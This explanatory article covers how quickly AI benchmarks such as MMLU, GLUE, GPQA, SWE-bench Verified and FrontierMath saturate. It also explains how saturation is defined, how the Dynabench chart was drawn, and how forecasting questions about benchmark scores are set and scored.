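# How quickly AI benchmarks saturate, and why forecasting questions about them are set too low or too far out

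## What is a saturated benchmark, and how does a score settle a forecast?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems and track their progress. A benchmark saturates when the best systems score so close to the top that the differences between them mean little. Many recent benchmarks went from very low scores to saturation within a year or two of release. Forecasters predict these scores, often by estimating the probability that some system will reach a given score by a given date. AI systems have often reached the target well before the people who chose it thought likely.

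MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is one of the best-known benchmarks. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. One sample question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and offers the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, because both ends count. The system being tested picks an option for each of the 14,079 test questions, a program compares its choices with the answer key, and the score is the percentage it got right. The floor is 25%, which is what random guessing earns.

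The best score, or state of the art, is the highest score any system has reached by a given date, so it cannot fall. When MMLU came out, the best score was 48.9%, from a question-answering model called UnifiedQA. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks, and it varies greatly with who those people are. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, based on the results of test-takers at the 95th percentile of the real exams behind the questions, and on educated guesses where no such results existed. The best system at release scored 14 points above the first baseline and 41 points below the second. Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for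 models that handle images and text. It found that 52 gave no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit for the people tested.

The ceiling is the highest score a system can realistically reach. It is often below 100% because some questions are faulty. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark contains errors. Some questions are unclear, some have no correct option or several, and some have the wrong answer in the key. In the virology section, 57% of the questions they checked were faulty. A system with perfect knowledge would score about 93.5% if it lost every faulty question, or about 95% if it matched the key on a quarter of them by luck. A system can exceed this ceiling if it has memorised the answer key from its training data, because it can then match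 the key even where the key is wrong. Gema and colleagues saw possible signs of this in law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones.

### Three meanings of saturation

Some writers call a benchmark saturated once AI systems pass the human baseline. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) takes a similar approach in its well-known chart of benchmark saturation, which uses human performance as the zero line. Any weakness in the baseline is also a weakness in this definition. MMLU was already saturated at its release if the baseline is crowd workers, but was still years from saturation if the baseline is experts.

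Others mean that the best score has come near the ceiling. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, point out that a flat curve of best scores does not prove this. Scores can also stop rising because the technology has stalled or because researchers have lost interest in the benchmark and stopped running their systems on it.

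In the remaining sense, a benchmark is saturated when it can no longer tell the best systems apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation this way, but requires the top systems to be both statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, which it infers from the best scores so far. If the systems are indistinguishable but far from the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a better generation of models may end. The paper also turns its definition into a statistical index, which leaves out human baselines because many benchmarks lack one and because systems above the human level can still differ measurably from each other.

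To illustrate the differences, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, a human baseline of 60% and a ceiling of 95%, and the three best systems score as follows over one year.

| Month | Three best scores (%) | Above the human baseline? | Near the ceiling? | Best systems distinguishable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 41, 40, 39 | No | No | No |
| July | 78, 73, 68 | Yes | No | Yes |
| December | 94.1, 93.8, 93.4 | Yes | Yes | No |

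In July the benchmark is saturated under the human-baseline definition. It is not saturated under the other two, because the best system is still 17 points below the ceiling and the three systems' scores are clearly separated. By December it is saturated under all three definitions. The January scores show stagnation, because they are close together but far below the ceiling.

Two scores are "clearly apart" here if the gap between them is statistically significant at the usual 95% level. A score is an estimate, because a different sample of similar questions would have given a slightly different number. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas. If each question is either right or wrong, a score p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.3 points for the July leader and 1.4 for the runner-up. The standard error of the gap is the square root of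 the sum of their squares, or 1.9 points. To be significant, the gap has to exceed 1.96 times its standard error, about 3.8 points, and the July gap of 5 points does.

In December the same calculation puts the bar at 2.1 points, but only 0.7 points separate the first and third systems. Comparing systems question by question is a more sensitive test, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. If the correlation between two systems' results is 0.5, the December bar drops to 1.5 points, still about twice the gap. The same problem occurs on real benchmarks. On a test of a few thousand questions, a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons. The noise can also be larger than the simple formula suggests. Where questions come in related groups, such as several on one reading passage, Miller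 found standard errors up to three times as large.

MMLU is now nearly saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several leading models score above 90%, which is higher than the estimate for human experts and within a few points of the ceiling, and says the benchmark is less able to separate them. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 gave no MMLU score, but that alone would be weak evidence of saturation, since a developer may leave out a test because of its cost or to make a model look better.

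The term "saturation" is best reserved for when the top scores are bunched near a benchmark's ceiling and no longer separate the best systems. Time to saturation is then the number of months from the benchmark's release to a specified sign of saturation. A top score of 90% is a common choice because anyone can check it, but it is only a proxy. If a benchmark's ceiling is 99%, two systems scoring 90% and 96% may still be easy to tell apart.

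### The parts of a forecasting question

A forecasting question is written so that a third party can mark a prediction right or wrong. A question about a benchmark needs a threshold score, a deadline, and a source for the official score. The question horizon is the time from when the question opens to its deadline. Once the outcome is known, the organisers settle the question by its written rules, a step forecasters call resolution.

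Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) includes nearly all of these parts. The benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. The question opened on 6 February 2026, so its horizon is a little over ten months. The source is the Center for AI Safety's online dashboard as it stands at about 5 p.m. Eastern Time on the final day. The question text also gives the best score shortly before opening, 38.3%, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Forecasters divide 100% probability among seven brackets, from "less than 40%" to "75% or more", rather than forecasting against a single threshold.

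Naming the source matters because two testers can report different scores for the same model, depending on the tools and computing time they allow it. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, one of the largest forecasting platforms, tell writers to name an authoritative source and to say what happens if it stops publishing. They also recommend a test, which they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, of whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if the event happened. "Will AI be good at mathematics by 2027?" fails this test, while a question about a score on a named benchmark, from a named source, on a named day, passes it.

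Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous when the facts are too unclear to decide it. If the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed, Metaculus annuls the question and nobody gets a score. It annulled one question in *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, a group of questions with a deadline of September 2026. That question covered the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems.

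Benchmark questions come in three common forms, and the same platform has examples of each:

- **Yes or no by a date.** Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved No. Forecasters gave a single probability.
- **The score on a date.** Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) called for a spread of probability over possible scores.
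- **The date a score is reached.** Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) concerns RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which scores are not percentages and can exceed 1. Forecasters spread their probability over the calendar.

The forms are closely related. Because a best score never falls, the best score on 31 December is at least 85% exactly when a system first reached 85% on or before that date, so the two statements must have the same probability. A full forecast of the score on 31 December therefore gives the probability for every yes-or-no question with that deadline, whatever its threshold, and a full forecast of the date when a system first reaches 85% does the same for every deadline at that threshold. A yes-or-no question covers only one point of these larger forecasts, because the question's writer chooses a single threshold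 and deadline.

### Reading a forecast

A forecast in the form of a distribution gives a probability for each range of outcomes, and forecasters usually summarise it with percentiles. The forecaster sees a 25% chance that the outcome will fall below the 25th percentile, a 50% chance that it will fall below the 50th, or median, and a 25% chance that it will be above the 75th. In a snapshot of the FrontierMath question on the score at the end of 2025, the combined prediction of the 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7%, a 25th percentile of 52% and a 75th percentile of 78.5%. It therefore gave an even chance of a score between 52% and 78.5%, and a less than one in four chance of a score above 85%.

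*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, gives the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 as 40.7%. That is below the forecasters' 25th percentile, so they had expected too high a score. One such miss is unremarkable, because a quarter of outcomes should fall below the 25th percentile even when a forecaster's probabilities are accurate.

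A forecaster gives outcomes above their 95th percentile a 5% chance in total, so one should happen about once in twenty questions. One such outcome may be bad luck. If the forecasts were accurate, the chance of two or more in four unrelated questions would be about 1.4%, so if that happened, it would be reasonable to conclude that the forecaster's distributions were too low or too narrow. But benchmark questions are seldom unrelated. A single strong new model can raise scores on several benchmarks in the same week, and four surprises are then not much stronger evidence than one.

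Unexpectedly fast progress produces a result above the 95th percentile on a question about scores, but below the 5th on a question about dates, because the date comes early. In an August 2025 snapshot of the RE-Bench question, the 25th percentile was 4 September 2026 and the median was 31 March 2027, so a score of 1.5 in the autumn of 2025 would have been surprisingly early.

We learn little from a forecasting question whose answer is almost certain. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists among the common failures choosing numbers that make the answer obvious, such as asking whether global investment in AI research would stay below $100 trillion in 2020. In information theory, the expected information in a yes-or-no answer with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 at 90% and 0.08 at 99%.

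Such a question also does little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. The logarithmic score, a standard way to mark forecasts, is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of two people who say 99% and 99.9%. If the answer is yes, their scores differ by 0.009. If they had said 50% and 70%, the difference would have been 0.34, nearly forty times as much.

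Forecasters also learn little from a question if a system passes its threshold soon after the question opens. Suppose the best score is 38%, the threshold is 40% and the deadline is ten months off. The next model release will probably settle the question, and the answer will be "yes" whether the score at the deadline is 42% or 90%. If forecasters had thought 40% unlikely, the quick "yes" shows that they were badly wrong, but not by how much, because the answer doesn't reflect any progress beyond the threshold.

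This affects questions about a score or a date less, but they are limited by the range of answers the writer chooses. Metaculus advises making the range wide enough to cover most possible outcomes, and leaving its ends open if there is even a small chance that the answer could fall outside. If it does, the question resolves only as above or below the range, and the official result doesn't show how far outside the answer was.

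## What did the Dynabench plot show, and how was it drawn?

The idea that benchmarks saturate faster and faster comes in large part from a chart on the first page of a 2021 paper by Kiela and colleagues. They used it to make the case for Dynabench, a platform on which people write questions that fool a current AI model and other people check the answers. When a better model appears, the question writers start a new round against it, so the benchmark should stay hard for longer than a fixed set of questions.

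The chart has one line per benchmark, which shows how close the best systems had come to human performance over time. Potts (2021), in *Towards more meaningful benchmarks for natural language understanding*, a lecture by one of the paper's authors, presented it under the heading "Benchmarks saturate faster than ever". It has six lines:

- MNIST, on recognising handwritten digits
- Switchboard, on transcribing conversations
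- ImageNet, on naming what is in a photograph
- SQuAD 1.1, on answering questions about Wikipedia passages
- SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage doesn't answer
- GLUE, a set of nine tasks in understanding English sentences

Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), which announced the platform, gives times for three of these. Researchers took about 18 years to reach human level on MNIST, about six to pass it on ImageNet and about one to pass it on GLUE. MNIST dates from 1998, ImageNet from 2009 and GLUE from 2018, so systems caught up with people in about 2016, 2015 and 2019. These dates fall within about four years of each other, so a single burst of progress in the late 2010s that lifted scores on old and new benchmarks together would produce much the same picture as a steady acceleration. Three benchmarks are too few to tell the two apart.

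### From raw scores to lines

Raw scores on these benchmarks are not comparable. A GLUE score, for example, averages accuracies and correlation coefficients, while ImageNet counts correctly labelled photographs. The chart therefore puts every benchmark on a common scale. Kiela and three co-authors explained the method in 2023 in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a post for the company Contextual AI that also updated the chart. The starting score is the best baseline in the paper that introduced the benchmark, meaning the best result among the systems its creators tried. A later score X then becomes

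(X − Human) / |Start − Human|

The starting score comes out at −1 and the human baseline at 0. Anything positive is above the human baseline.

GLUE is a good worked example. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced the benchmark in April 2018. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) put the score at launch at 70.0 and the human score at 87.1, a gap of 17.1 points. Google's language model BERT scored 80.5, which becomes (80.5 − 87.1) / 17.1, or −0.39. The best score was 83.9 on 24 May 2019 and 88.4 by early July, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). The line therefore crossed zero between 13 and 15 months after GLUE appeared. Kiela and colleagues wrote that GLUE saturated "within a year", which is slightly too short if saturation means passing the human baseline.

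The choice of starting score affects the line's shape. The SuperGLUE paper also gives 63.7 as GLUE's best baseline without some of the newer training techniques. The last column below shows the result if GLUE's creators had tried no stronger baseline than that.

| GLUE result | Raw score | Scaled, start 70.0 | Scaled, start 63.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at launch | 70.0 | −1.00 | −0.73 |
| BERT | 80.5 | −0.39 | −0.28 |
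| Best on 24 May 2019 | 83.9 | −0.19 | −0.14 |
| Best in early July 2019 | 88.4 | +0.08 | +0.06 |

The crossing date is the same in both columns, but with the weaker baseline, over a quarter of the climb to human level would have come from systems that already existed at launch. A benchmark whose creators put little work into their baselines can show a burst of early progress for this reason alone.

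Every line rises one unit between its start and the human baseline, so its average slope is one divided by the number of years it takes. A line that takes 18 years rises by 0.06 a year, and one that takes 15 months rises by 0.8 a year. The slope doesn't show how many points the systems gained. They had to gain 17 points on GLUE to reach the human baseline, and 41 on MMLU to match the estimate for experts. One point moves the GLUE line by 0.058 and the MMLU line by 0.024, so a steeper line can represent a smaller improvement.

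### The 2023 update

The update added six benchmarks. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, which republishes the data with the start at −100 instead of −1, lists them alongside the original six:

- SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE
- HellaSwag, on predicting how a described scene continues
- MMLU
- GSM8K, on school mathematics problems
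- HumanEval, on writing short programs
- BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of reasoning tasks on which earlier models did worse than people

Models overtook humans on SuperGLUE sooner than its creators expected. The creators had run BERT on the candidate tasks and dropped those it did too well on. On the remaining tasks, the best baseline scored 71.5 against 89.8 for humans, and they expected the gaps to be "challenging to close". By April 2021, less than two years later, Kiela and colleagues found models above humans on the leaderboard. GLUE's creators had likewise thought that solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods". That may well have been true of the methods of early 2018, but BERT and its successors soon replaced them.

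By 2023, Contextual AI considered HellaSwag basically solved and most of the other new benchmarks close to saturation, except BIG-Bench Hard, where systems had closed less of the gap to human performance. It also said that some of the newer curves were slightly less steep than the older ones, and attributed this to a change in how researchers tested models. Researchers usually trained systems on each GLUE task's own examples, up to 393,000 per task, before testing them. After GPT-3, they increasingly gave a model only a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot testing) or none (zero-shot testing).

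The difference can be large. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) cites a zero-shot score of 58.0 for ChatGPT on COPA, a SuperGLUE task with two possible answers, where guessing scores 50. The best specialised system scored 99.4. A chart that runs from GLUE to GSM8K therefore mixes two kinds of test, and the switch to the harder kind probably makes progress on the newer benchmarks look slower than it was.

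*Science* used the original Dynabench chart in an article on AI progress, and *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces a similar one, with results up to 2024, from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*.

### Who are the humans at zero?

When GLUE came out, the human score that would serve as its zero line in the plot was unknown. GLUE's creators had measured human performance only on a small diagnostic set, for which six language researchers labelled 50 sentence pairs. Nangia and Bowman used crowd workers to measure the human score a year later, when the best system was already within about three points of it. The workers saw brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, then labelled up to 500 test examples, with five workers voting on each answer.

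Nangia and Bowman called the result a conservative estimate, and their data support this. On CoLA, a GLUE task about whether sentences are grammatical, the workers scored 66.4 and the best system scored 65.4, but doctoral students in linguistics had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. On another task, about whether two questions mean the same thing, BERT beat the workers by more than 12 points on one of the two measures, after training on 364,000 examples. Some of the workers' errors came from unclear instructions or labels. On the examples where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT scored 83.5, a gap of 10.2 points instead of 6.6.

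SQuAD has similar problems. For version 1.1, its creators collected at least three workers' answers to each question and scored one against the others to measure human performance. The human score could fall if two careful readers highlighted slightly different phrases. The workers earned $9 an hour and were advised to answer five questions every two minutes. Declerck and colleagues think this method probably understates human ability. They also found weaknesses in SuperGLUE. Its human score on one task is based on 100 questions, 3% of the test set, and the workers on another task earned $3.60 an hour.

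A low human baseline makes the crossing date too early, but it creates a trend towards shorter times only if newer benchmarks have weaker baselines than older ones. The size of the error also depends on how fast scores are rising. GLUE's best score rose 4.5 points in about six weeks in summer 2019, so at that pace a baseline a few points higher would have delayed the crossing by weeks. The delay could be much longer on a benchmark where progress had slowed.

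Even a sound human baseline covers only the questions in the test. Potts used a passage about the quarterback John Elway to show how fragile some SQuAD scores were. Researchers added an irrelevant sentence about a made-up player, and a model that had answered correctly gave the made-up name instead. Across a set of passages altered this way, the best system's score fell from 81.1 to 39.4. Kiela and colleagues also warned in the Dynabench paper that systems above the human baseline still failed on simple examples.

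### Which benchmarks got a line?

The Dynabench plot uses well-known benchmarks, which attract the most effort. Ott and colleagues found that, among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the rest combined. More attempts give more chances of a record, so famous benchmarks may well saturate sooner than obscure ones of equal difficulty.

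AI systems took longer to match people on some less famous benchmarks from the same period. On MathQA, a 2019 set of mathematics questions, people scored 87% and the best system only 54.2% when Declerck and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023. People were also still eight points ahead on XTREME, a 2020 benchmark covering dozens of languages. Neither benchmark is on the chart, and including them would have made it less dramatic. They don't prove that progress was slow, though, because a low best score on a neglected benchmark may partly mean that nobody had tried the newest models on it.

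The year such a chart is drawn also matters. By 2021, a benchmark from 2018 could have reached human level only if it took three years or less, while MNIST had had more than two decades. Any 2018 benchmarks that were going to take ten years were still below human level, and if the chart left them out, only the fast ones remained to represent 2018.

### A much larger sample

Ott and colleagues took results in bulk from Papers With Code, a public repository of benchmark scores, instead of hand-picking benchmarks. Their data cover 3,765 benchmarks across 947 tasks in computer vision and language. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more points in time, so the rest had little history to study.

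Before sorting the histories by shape, they kept only those with at least five record-setting results spread over at least a year. This left 654 benchmarks and 1,079 curves, as some benchmarks report several measures, such as accuracy and error rate. A clustering algorithm called a self-organising map then sorted the curves into three groups of similar shape.

| Pattern | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
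| Fairly steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little change (saturation or stagnation) | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The steep climb to human level in the Dynabench chart is therefore not typical of benchmarks. Still, Ott and colleagues concluded that a significant fraction of benchmarks moved quickly towards saturation or stagnation, especially in recent years. In language tasks, the large jumps clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019, when GLUE was released and models then passed its human baseline.

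The last row of the table matters most for forecasting because more than a fifth of the curves were nearly flat before they shot up. A forecaster who expected a flat stretch to continue would sometimes have been badly wrong. Ott and colleagues found no clear rule for when the bursts came, and described progress on benchmarks as "rather unpredictable".

These shares are rough. Ott and colleagues checked a sample of 365 papers and estimated that Papers With Code held only about a third of all record-setting results. Missing records can change a curve's shape. Steady progress looks like a burst if the repository lacks the results in the middle, and like stagnation if it lacks the latest ones. The 654 benchmarks are also only 17% of the full set, the ones on which researchers kept reporting new records, so we can infer little from their curves about benchmarks that researchers tried once or twice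 and dropped.

### Early warnings from the AI Index

Stanford's annual AI Index report treated scores that had stopped rising as a sign of saturation. According to Ott and colleagues, the 2021 edition found that gains in computer vision were flattening, while language models were outpacing the available tests of question answering and language understanding.

By 2023 the slowdown had spread to many benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports that the AI Index team compared each year's best score with the previous year's on more than 50 benchmarks and found minimal progress on most. Vanessa Parli, a member of the Index's steering committee, concluded that there "just isn't really any improvement to be made". The best accuracy on ImageNet was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points in 2022. On a test of questions about images, the best system scored 84.3%, compared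 with about 80% for people.

The yearly comparison is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests, because a benchmark can have a flat year without being near its ceiling. A score of 84.3% may leave plenty of room for improvement even if it is above the human baseline. The published report is also incomplete. It includes just over 20 of the roughly 50 benchmarks, and the team left some out because their scores had barely changed.

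## How long have benchmarks from MMLU to FrontierMath lasted?

MMLU came out in September 2020, and its best score took 39 months to reach 90%. FrontierMath came out in November 2024 with far harder questions, and its best score took at most 22 months to reach 90%. Most other well-known benchmarks whose best scores have reached 90% took between 18 and 42 months, but some less famous ones have gone longer without reaching it.

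On MMLU, Google reported 90.0% for its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023, almost exactly the level that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for human experts. The initial score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems released in March 2021, was 6.9%. OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% on a 500-question sample of it in September 2024, 42 months later. When HumanEval was released in July 2021, OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of its programming problems at the first attempt. GPT-4o solved 90.2% in May 2024, 34 months later. These MATH and HumanEval results are for models that answer once. Systems that made many attempts, or ran and corrected their own code, reached similar scores earlier.

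*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted growth curves to the best scores on several benchmarks up to December 2025. The MMLU curve levels off at 94%, close to the ceiling expected from its faulty questions. The HumanEval curve levels off at 104%, which is impossible, so such fits are only a rough guide to a benchmark's ceiling.

The next table covers six newer benchmarks. Each date is a month by which some system had reached the threshold, with the months since the benchmark's release in brackets. A dash means the score in the last column is below the threshold. Stronger models have come out since early 2026, so most scores in the last column are lower limits on today's best scores.

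| Benchmark | Released | Best score at release | Human baseline | 50% | 80% | 90% | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 42% | 81% | Jun 2024 (7) | Mar 2025 (16) | Late 2025 (about 24) | 93%, end of 2025 |
| OSWorld | Apr 2024 | 12% | 72% | Sep 2025 (17) | – | – | 75%, early 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 33% | A little over 80% (implied) | Dec 2024 (4) | Nov 2025 (15) | – | 87.6%, Apr 2026 |
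| Cybench | Aug 2024 | 15% | None | During 2025 | Dec 2025 (16) | Early 2026 (about 18) | 93%, early 2026 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Nov 2024 | 2% | None | Early 2026 (about 16) | Sep 2026 (22) | Sep 2026 (22) | 94%, Sep 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | 9% | None | Apr 2026 (15) | – | – | Over 50%, Apr 2026 |

Many of these figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which collects scores from leaderboards and company announcements and assumes that the companies' own figures are accurate. The April 2026 figure for Humanity's Last Exam is from AI Accelerator Institute's *The age of AI evangelism is over*.

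Cybench has only 40 tasks, all from professional hacking contests. The fastest human team took two minutes to solve the easiest and almost 25 hours to solve the hardest. A system that scores 93% has solved 37 tasks. With only three left, each worth 2.5 percentage points, Cybench can hardly separate the best systems any more.

OSWorld tests whether an AI agent can carry out everyday jobs on a computer, such as editing files and using several applications together. Computer science students completed about 72% of its tasks. Sources differ on when AI systems matched them. Stanford HAI gives a best score of 66.3% for 2025. Epoch AI first gave the same figure for the end of the year, then raised it to 72.6%, which is level with the students. Arahi AI, a company that sells AI agents, reports 75.0% for GPT-5.4 on a revised version called OSWorld-Verified.

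### GPQA and the arrival of reasoning models

GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", is a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry, designed so that nobody could simply look up the answers. People who had doctorates, or were studying for them, were paid to write questions in their own fields. On the full set of 448 questions, other experts in the same field scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they could use the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing would have earned 25%.

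Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the experts generally got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. Stanford HAI uses an expert baseline of 81.2% for this subset, which probably overstates the experts' accuracy because the questions were chosen partly based on their answers. When OpenAI launched o1, it recruited a separate group of people with doctorates, who scored 69.7%.

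Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on dozens of models under its own conditions, so its record is fairly consistent. The best model available when GPQA came out, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 42%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 54% in June 2024, a gain of 12 points in seven months. OpenAI then released its first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The smaller o1-mini scored up to 62% in September 2024, and the full o1 scored 77% in December, 23 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score six months earlier.

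A comparison of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests that the jump came from training in reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, released in late December 2024, scored 57%. DeepSeek-R1, released less than a month later, was the same base model with further training in reasoning, and it scored 72%. Models without such training improved much less over this period. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 48%, about the same as the May version.

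The change went well beyond GPQA. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, and the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on it since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models.

Whether AI overtook the experts in 2024 or 2025 depends on the baseline and the tester. With the 69.7% baseline, o1 passed them in December 2024. With the 81.2% baseline, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to clearly pass them in Epoch's tests, scoring 84% in March 2025. Stanford HAI dates the crossing to late 2024 because OpenAI had by then announced a score of 87.7% for o3. Epoch measured 82% for the version of o3 released in April 2025.

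By the end of 2025 the best score on GPQA Diamond was 93%, above the 92% at which Krakauer's fitted curve levels off. The benchmark was then saturated, in the sense that it no longer separated the leading models. With 198 questions, the standard error of a 93% score is 1.8 points. Two models' scores have to differ by about 5 points for the difference to be statistically significant, so a model that scores 89% may be as good as the leader.

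A larger benchmark can remain useful at similarly high scores. MMLU-Pro, a 2024 successor to MMLU, has over 12,000 questions with ten options each. In early 2026, the best model scored 91.2% and the fifteenth-best scored 87.0%. Stanford HAI describes these models as tightly clustered, but with this many questions, a gap of about 0.8 points is statistically significant. The top model is therefore clearly ahead of the fifteenth, though models ranked next to each other are often only 0.1 points apart.

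### SWE-bench and the tests that rejected correct answers

SWE-bench, released in October 2023, measures whether AI can fix real software problems. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects, where a user reported a problem and a programmer later fixed it. The AI system gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. It gets credit only if the new code passes every hidden test. These tests check that the problem is fixed and that nothing else has broken. At release, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, according to Codesota's *SWE-bench*.

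OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes unfair tasks in the original SWE-bench. Some had tests that were too specific or unrelated to the reported problem, and others had reports too vague to show what the fix should do. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. With the best supporting software, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33% of the new set.

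Codesota reports a climb from 1.96% to 87.6% in 30 months, but part of that climb came from removing bad tasks, because the first figure is from the original benchmark and the second is from Verified.

Scores on Verified then rose quickly. By the end of 2024, a coding agent from Amazon had reached 55% and OpenAI had announced 71.7% for o3. The next nine points took almost a year. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, which was still the best score at the end of the year. The median forecaster in a survey had expected 88%, so the benchmark lasted longer than forecasters thought it would.

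#### Was the best score 81% or nearly 100%?

Summaries of the 2026 AI Index often give a very different figure for the end of 2025, "near 100%". The Index reports that performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025, but this refers to a chart on which Stanford HAI shows every score as a percentage of the human baseline. "Close to 100%" therefore means AI was nearly level with people. If the best raw score was 80.9%, the baseline must be a little over 80%.

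Elsewhere in the same chapter, the Index gives a raw best score of 76.8% for February 2026. This score is also for Claude Opus 4.5, but it comes from a test that ran every model through the same simple agent program, while Anthropic's 80.9% comes from its own setup. Both measurements are legitimate, and a difference of this size is common. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its agent software and raised its limits on the length of the models' work in February 2026. The best answer to the original question is 80.9%, the highest score any developer had reported by the end of 2025.

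#### How high can a score on Verified go?

Slow progress on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 led OpenAI to check whether the remaining tasks could be solved at all. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its review of the 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and serious flaws were found in 59.4% of them, or about 82.

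Most of the flawed tasks had tests that were too narrow. In one, users of pylint, a code-checking tool, had asked for its diagrams to show Python's type hints. The programmer who added the feature named a function `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load it by that name. Their request doesn't include the name, so a correct solution that calls its function something else fails. In other tasks the tests were too wide. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs, so a system that fixes only the described bug fails.

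If no model could solve the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Epoch AI's estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors would put it between 90% and 95%. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty tasks explained the stall near 80%, because models had between them solved 87% of the tasks in its tests.

Models can score above the lower ceiling. The *SWE-bench Verified* page on There's AI For That, which collects developers' scores, lists 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. That is 438 tasks, so the model must have solved at least 20 of the flawed ones. A flawed test rejects many correct solutions but accepts one that happens to match the original programmer's choices.

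A model can match those choices by remembering them, because the projects and their original fixes are public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting named `edit_only` that the report didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's history. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task to see what they remembered. Each of the three sometimes reproduced original fixes or details of task descriptions word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's ID number.

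A score in the high eighties on SWE-bench Verified is hard to interpret because it may reflect better programming, better guesses about what the hidden tests check, or better memory of the original fixes. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark no longer showed real progress in programming, so it stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

SWE-Bench Pro, from Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety has also switched its dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. According to Codesota, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored over 70% on SWE-Bench Verified but only about 23% on Pro.

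### Which FrontierMath reached 94%?

FrontierMath has two parts, and reports often give a score without saying which part it covers. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 290 problems, not counting public examples. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025, has 48 even harder problems.

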